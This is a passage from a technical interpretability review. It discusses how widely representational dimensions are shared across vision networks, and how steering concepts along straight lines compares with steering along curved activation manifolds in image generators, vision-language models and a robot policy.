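where σ sets the scale for each network. They then approximated the table S by WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, with a weight for every picture. One dimension might give high weights to pictures of food, for example.

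Mahner and colleagues measured how widely each dimension is shared by matching the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its matches, corrected for chance agreement. The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network gave a typical ceiling of 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Untrained networks scored near zero, which suggests that the shared dimensions come from training.

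People found the more universal dimensions much easier to interpret. The researchers showed raters the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. Raters could find no theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, alone or together with appearance. Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74), and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76).

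A dimension can be important to a network without being shared with others. Removing a dimension made the approximation less accurate, but the size of the drop was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality (correlation 0.01). A featurizer that found only shared, easily named concepts would therefore miss much of what distinguishes pictures within each network.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons used too few networks to rule out an effect. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell pictures apart, gave much higher universality than other self-supervised methods, but with only ten networks the difference was not statistically significant. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures, universality depended strongly on the type of task. Recognising objects or scenes produced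 the most universal dimensions, and simple two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise produced the least universal ones.

The study doesn't establish whether other networks have the lighting blocks. It includes two versions of the original DINO but neither DINOv2 nor DINOv3, and it uses one vector per picture instead of patch tokens. The least universal dimensions were the ones that varied most between pictures of the same kind of object. Lighting varies between such pictures too, so there is some reason to expect lighting concepts to be less widely shared, although dimensions that raters called purely visual were about equally common at every level of universality.

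The method may also understate agreement about curved concepts. Fel and colleagues note that preserving similarities can produce units that tile a manifold. Two networks might represent hue by the same circle, but the analysis could divide it at different points in each, and the resulting dimensions would match poorly. The ceiling of 0.84 limits this problem when the division depends only on the random start, but not when the networks space the colours slightly differently. For lighting, a more direct approach would be to train a BSF on each of several networks, show every network the same renders, and compare how the sun positions are arranged within each BSF's best block.

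## Whether the network uses the shape: steering and other interventions

DINOv3's lighting blocks tracked the sun's position, but this doesn't show that the network uses them, or that it uses more than one direction of their shape.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, gives a simple example of a shape that a readout can miss. In the example, a quantity t produces the activation (t, cos t, sin t), which traces a helix as t increases. A linear probe can recover t exactly from the first number alone. It would work equally well if the other two numbers traced a figure eight or stayed at zero, so we can't infer the shape of the path from the probe's success. A later layer that used only the first number would also ignore the turns of the helix.

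To find out whether the turns matter, researchers have to change the second and third numbers while the network runs and compare the outputs. If an output stays the same, it doesn't depend on those numbers. If it changes, the result is harder to interpret, because almost any large edit disturbs a network. To show that the turns matter, the edit should have a larger effect than equally large edits in random directions, and the effect should match the concept. Task-induced metrics estimate such effects only for very small edits.

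### Three ways to change a concept

The usual way to steer a network is to add a fixed vector to its activations. In Goodfire's example, the vector for truthfulness is the average activation for several true statements minus the average for similar false ones. One then scales this vector up or down and adds it to any activation.

On a circle, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the starting point. The vector that leads from 0 degrees to 60 degrees on a circle of radius 1 has these effects elsewhere:

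| Starting angle | Angle after adding the vector | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60° | 1 |
| 60° | 90° | 1.73 |
| 120° | 120° | 2 |
| 180° | 150° | 1.73 |
| 240° | 180° | 1 |
| 300° | Undefined | 0 |

Adding the same vector to each of six points on a circle turns one forward by 60 degrees and another back by 60 degrees. It moves a third directly away from the centre and sends a fourth to the centre. Only two of the six results lie on the circle.

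*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* states the general condition. If φ(u) is the activation for the value u, a fixed vector v can follow the concept only if

φ(u + δ) − φ(u) ≈ vδ

for every starting value u and every step δ in the range of interest. A straight segment meets this condition, and a short stretch of a gentle curve nearly does. The helix doesn't. Adding δ to its first coordinate changes the probe's reading by exactly δ, but after half a turn the activation is 2 units from where the helix puts that value. The probe cannot detect the error, so a concept that is easy to read along one direction may still be hard to steer along it.

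A second method moves the activation in a straight line between two examples. Both ends are real activations, so problems can arise only between them. The midpoint of two points on the unit circle is 0.87 from the centre if they are 60 degrees apart, 0.5 if they are 120 degrees apart, and 0 if they are opposite. In Goodfire's simulation of a car in a valley, the garbled frames appeared in the middle of such paths. With photographs, a line between two whole activations also changes everything that differs between the pictures, so a researcher who wants to change one concept first has to isolate its contribution.

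The third method moves the activation along the curved set, which keeps it close to real activations as long as the fitted curve is accurate. Fitting the curve requires examples at many values of the concept, and the curve may differ from scene to scene. For instance, a curve fitted to the orientation of cups might not fit the orientation of lorries.

If later layers respond only to the angle, steering along a straight line between two points on the circle works as well as following the arc, even though the line leaves the circle. When the points are 120 degrees apart, for example, the line's midpoint has the same angle as the arc's midpoint but is half as far from the circle's center.

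### Setting a block's position in SDXL

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on the image generator SDXL and found a block for pretzels. They prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel, then ran four denoising steps with the block fixed at a position chosen from those that real activations had occupied. The pretzels varied with the position.

Fel and colleagues fitted a Kohonen map to each of the blocks representing hats, men and coffee. A Kohonen map is a grid fitted to a cloud of data points so that neighbouring grid points stay close together. They generated one picture for each grid point. The pictures changed gradually across the grid, and each region contained similar ones. Neither axis of the grid had a simple meaning. They expected this, since two meaningful axes would suggest two concepts with one direction each.

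This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers set the block's contents and the picture changed. But the evidence is mainly visual, and its two striking features could have other causes. The pictures may vary smoothly because neighbouring grid points are close together in activation space by construction, and a network that responds continuously will turn them into similar pictures. They may all show hats because the prompt asks for a hat. A block of 16 random directions might therefore also give smooth variations on a hat, though perhaps less interesting ones.

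Fel and colleagues write that an SAE's isolated directions don't follow these curved sets, but they don't show SAE steering on the same prompts or report scores for image quality or smoothness. Earlier experiments on language models showed that single atoms often steer weakly, but a fair comparison would let the SAE use several atoms at once. It would use edits of equal size and measure how much the image changes with each step and how often it degrades.

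The pictures also don't show whether the hats lie on a curved surface. A Kohonen map produces a two-dimensional sheet even from a solid 16-dimensional ball. For the pretzels, Fel and colleagues displayed the block with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together as it flattens a cloud of points but can distort the cloud's overall shape. One could test for curvature by moving in straight lines through the block, across regions with few real activations, and checking whether the pictures get worse there.

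### Swapping colours in vision-language models

Single directions worked well in a study with a clearer measure of success. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) edited the image tokens passed to the language model in three open models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

They computed a vector for each of six colours. The simplest method averaged the tokens for a shape of one colour in many positions, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. To change colour A into colour B, they replaced every token h with

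h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B.

For example, if a token has a component of 3 along red, the edit removes that component and adds a component of 3 along blue. A token with no red component is unchanged. The size of the edit therefore depends on the token's red component, whereas a fixed steering vector changes all tokens by the same amount.

Savietto and colleagues computed the vectors from synthetic shapes but tested them on 60 real photographs, ten for each colour. They counted each of 300 edits as a success if the model's answer changed from the true colour to the injected one. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue. They also made vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". For these edits to succeed, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unaffected.

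The table gives the percentage of successful edits for these averages, or centroids, and for two versions of a trained linear probe. The second version keeps only ten principal components, the number required for six colours and six shapes if colour and shape were independent.

| Source of the vectors | Colours: Qwen | InternVL | Gemma | Colour and shape: Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
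| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Probe, restricted | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Centroid | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The failed probes act as a rough control, since the same kind of edit along their directions rarely changed Qwen's or Gemma's answers. Their failure also fits the earlier distinction between a vector that detects stripes and the change that stripes make to an activation. But the comparison between probes and centroids is not quite even, because in the colour test the probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the centroids came from pictures of single objects.

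These results show that directions can control what a model reports about an image, but not that colour has a straight geometry. Savietto and colleagues computed centroids for 100 hues around the colour wheel in the same models, and the vectors formed a closed curve with the greens close together. On a plain circle, the similarity between two hues would fall steadily until they were opposite, but here it reached a minimum and then rose again, which suggests higher harmonics like those in InceptionV1's curve block.

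The successful swaps are compatible with the curve. If a token's colour contribution is r times the vector for red, the edit replaces it with r times the vector for blue, so the activation jumps from one point of a ring to another without passing through the middle. Both accounts predict that this will work, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. A better test would be to move a token's activation gradually from red to cyan, once through the centre and once around the ring, and ask the network for the colour at each step.

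### Do overlapping vectors cause mistakes?

Savietto and colleagues also used the vectors to explain why these models make mistakes in crowded scenes. If the vectors for two objects have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a token that contains only the second object still gives half the full reading for the first. A model might therefore report a purple heart when the picture contains a purple star and a blue heart.

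One experiment tested whether models could detect a particular combination in pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes. The pictures were grouped by how similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar distractor. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

Correlations between group averages leave out the variation within each group, so these values overstate how well the geometry predicts a single answer. The number of objects may also explain part of the effect. If distractors are chosen at random from the other 35 combinations, the chance that a given distractor shares the target's colour or shape is 29%, and the chance that at least one of ten does is about 97%. Pictures with more objects therefore tend to have higher maximum similarity, and they may also be harder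 for reasons unrelated to similarity.

In a second task, which avoids some of these difficulties, the models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most like a target colour. Savietto and colleagues measured how far the chosen answer's score exceeded the average of the others, and compared this margin with how clearly the chosen colour stood out as the most similar. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when they measured similarity with the concept vectors, and 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance around the colour wheel. But both measures predicted the chosen answer about equally well, with 67 to 75% accuracy.

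The colour wheel is a weak baseline because equal steps around it don't look equally large to people. A colour space designed to match human perception would be a fairer one. The evidence linking overlap to errors is correlational, unlike the steering results. To show that overlap causes errors, researchers would have to push two overlapping vectors apart in the running model and find that it confused the objects less often.

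### One concept at a time in a robot simulator

Like rendering software, a robot simulator lets a researcher change one concept and nothing else. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* studies MolmoBot, a network (called a policy) that chooses a robot's movements for picking up objects. One part, a vision-language model, receives a written instruction and pictures from two cameras. The other, the action expert, receives the robot's joint angles, draws on the vision-language model at every layer and outputs the movements.

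The study defines the realized geometry of concept i through the map

φᵢ(v; c) = E(a | zᵢ = v, other concepts = c),

which gives the average activation a when the concept has the value v and everything else stays fixed at c. The realized geometry is this map together with the path it traces as v varies. If contributions simply add, the path is the concept manifold shifted by a constant, because the other concepts contribute the same amount throughout. If they don't, the path changes shape with the scene.

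Some concepts were nearly flat. The positions of the gripper and of the target object each occupied a three-dimensional subspace, and straight movements in the world gave nearly straight paths inside it. Distance to the target was encoded along two directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. When the researchers removed 32 directions that predicted long distances, a new probe could no longer recover long distances but could still recover short ones. They tested this edit's effect only on probes, not on the robot's behaviour. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.04, but two fits of the same probe to different data gave directions with a similarity of only about 0.23, so the directions themselves are uncertain.

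Some interventions changed the robot's surroundings instead of its activations. To check whether a probe for contact between gripper and object was responding only to the usual timing of a grasp, the researchers moved the object into the gripper early, or away from it during a grasp. The probe still detected contact well above chance. In another test, they showed the policy the current frame twice, as if the arm had stopped. While the arm was reaching for an object, this raised the share of commands to close the gripper by 43 percentage points. These tests show what a representation or a policy responds to, but only edits to the activations can show which parts of the representation matter.

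### The wrist and the gripper

The clearest curve in the study comes from the wrist joint, which can turn from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. These two extremes are only about 14 degrees apart in space, but when the researchers moved the joint through its range with everything else fixed, the action expert's activations traced an open arc whose ends were far apart. They attribute this to the joint's limits, but the action expert also receives the angle as a plain number, which makes the two extremes very different inputs. Retraining the policy with the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs would separate the two explanations. Two other policies also showed an open arc on data from a real robot, but that sweep covered only 163 degrees, so even a perfectly circular representation would have produced an open arc.

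To steer along the arc, the researchers trained an autoencoder that mapped activations onto a circle. They moved a point 20 or 40 degrees around the circle in either direction, decoded it, and added the resulting change to the activation. They did not train the autoencoder on the seven test scenes.

For each degree the researchers wrote into the activation, the policy commanded the wrist to turn about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. When they repeated the edit at every step, the wrist ended up 1.0 to 1.3 degrees off in the opposite direction for every degree written. Probably the activation represents the wrist's current angle, and the policy corrects what appears to be an error. In the same way, a heating system whose thermometer reads two degrees too high leaves the room two degrees too cold.

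This is good evidence that the policy uses the angle, because random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a proportional response with a consistent sign. It is weaker evidence that the policy needs the arc, because the paper reports no wrist edits with a fixed vector. The paper argues that no single vector could make the edit, since the direction that advances the rotation changes along the arc.

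For the gripper, by contrast, a single direction was nearly enough. The researchers used gradients to find the change to an activation that would reverse the gripper's command while keeping the arm still. In a late layer of the action expert, one direction accounted for about 70% of the variance in these changes. Moving along it alone reversed the command but disturbed the arm more than the full edits did. In two other policies, tested on real-robot data, moving along one direction reversed the command in 94–96% of attempts, although that direction accounted for 59% of the variance in one policy and only 31% in the other. Open and closed are two states, and two points always lie on a line, so this result isn't evidence against continuous concepts having curved representations.

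The same method also gave a direct example of information that is present but has little effect. In MolmoBot's vision-language model, a probe could read the gripper command well from layer 20 onwards, but by layer 28, edits designed to reverse the command worked no better than a control edit. Only the last few layers of the action expert can still use the vision-language model at that depth, and they evidently don't use it for the gripper. The test was small, with 32 edits per layer.

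### Where a line and a curve would differ

On a circle, a straight line between two points 20 degrees apart strays from the arc by at most 1.5% of the radius, rising to 6% at 40 degrees and 83% at 160 degrees. The wrist edits were 20 and 40 degrees, so a straight path between the same two points would probably have worked almost as well. A single vector for all starting angles would likely fail, but that shows only that the direction has to change with the starting angle. The colour swaps skipped the middle of the ring, and the gripper has almost no middle positions.

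Goodfire's toy car is the best evidence here that a curved path can succeed where a straight one fails. In the larger models, these interventions show that outputs depend on particular directions and subspaces, but provide much less evidence that outputs depend on curvature.

The wrist would allow a stronger test. With the wrist at −80 degrees, a researcher could aim for 0 degrees either by following the arc or by going halfway along a straight line to the activation for +80 degrees. On a perfect circle, the straight-line edit would end about a sixth of the radius from the centre. If the policy corrected equally well for both edits, it would need only the angle. If it corrected properly only after the edit along the arc, its behaviour would depend on the activation staying near the curve.
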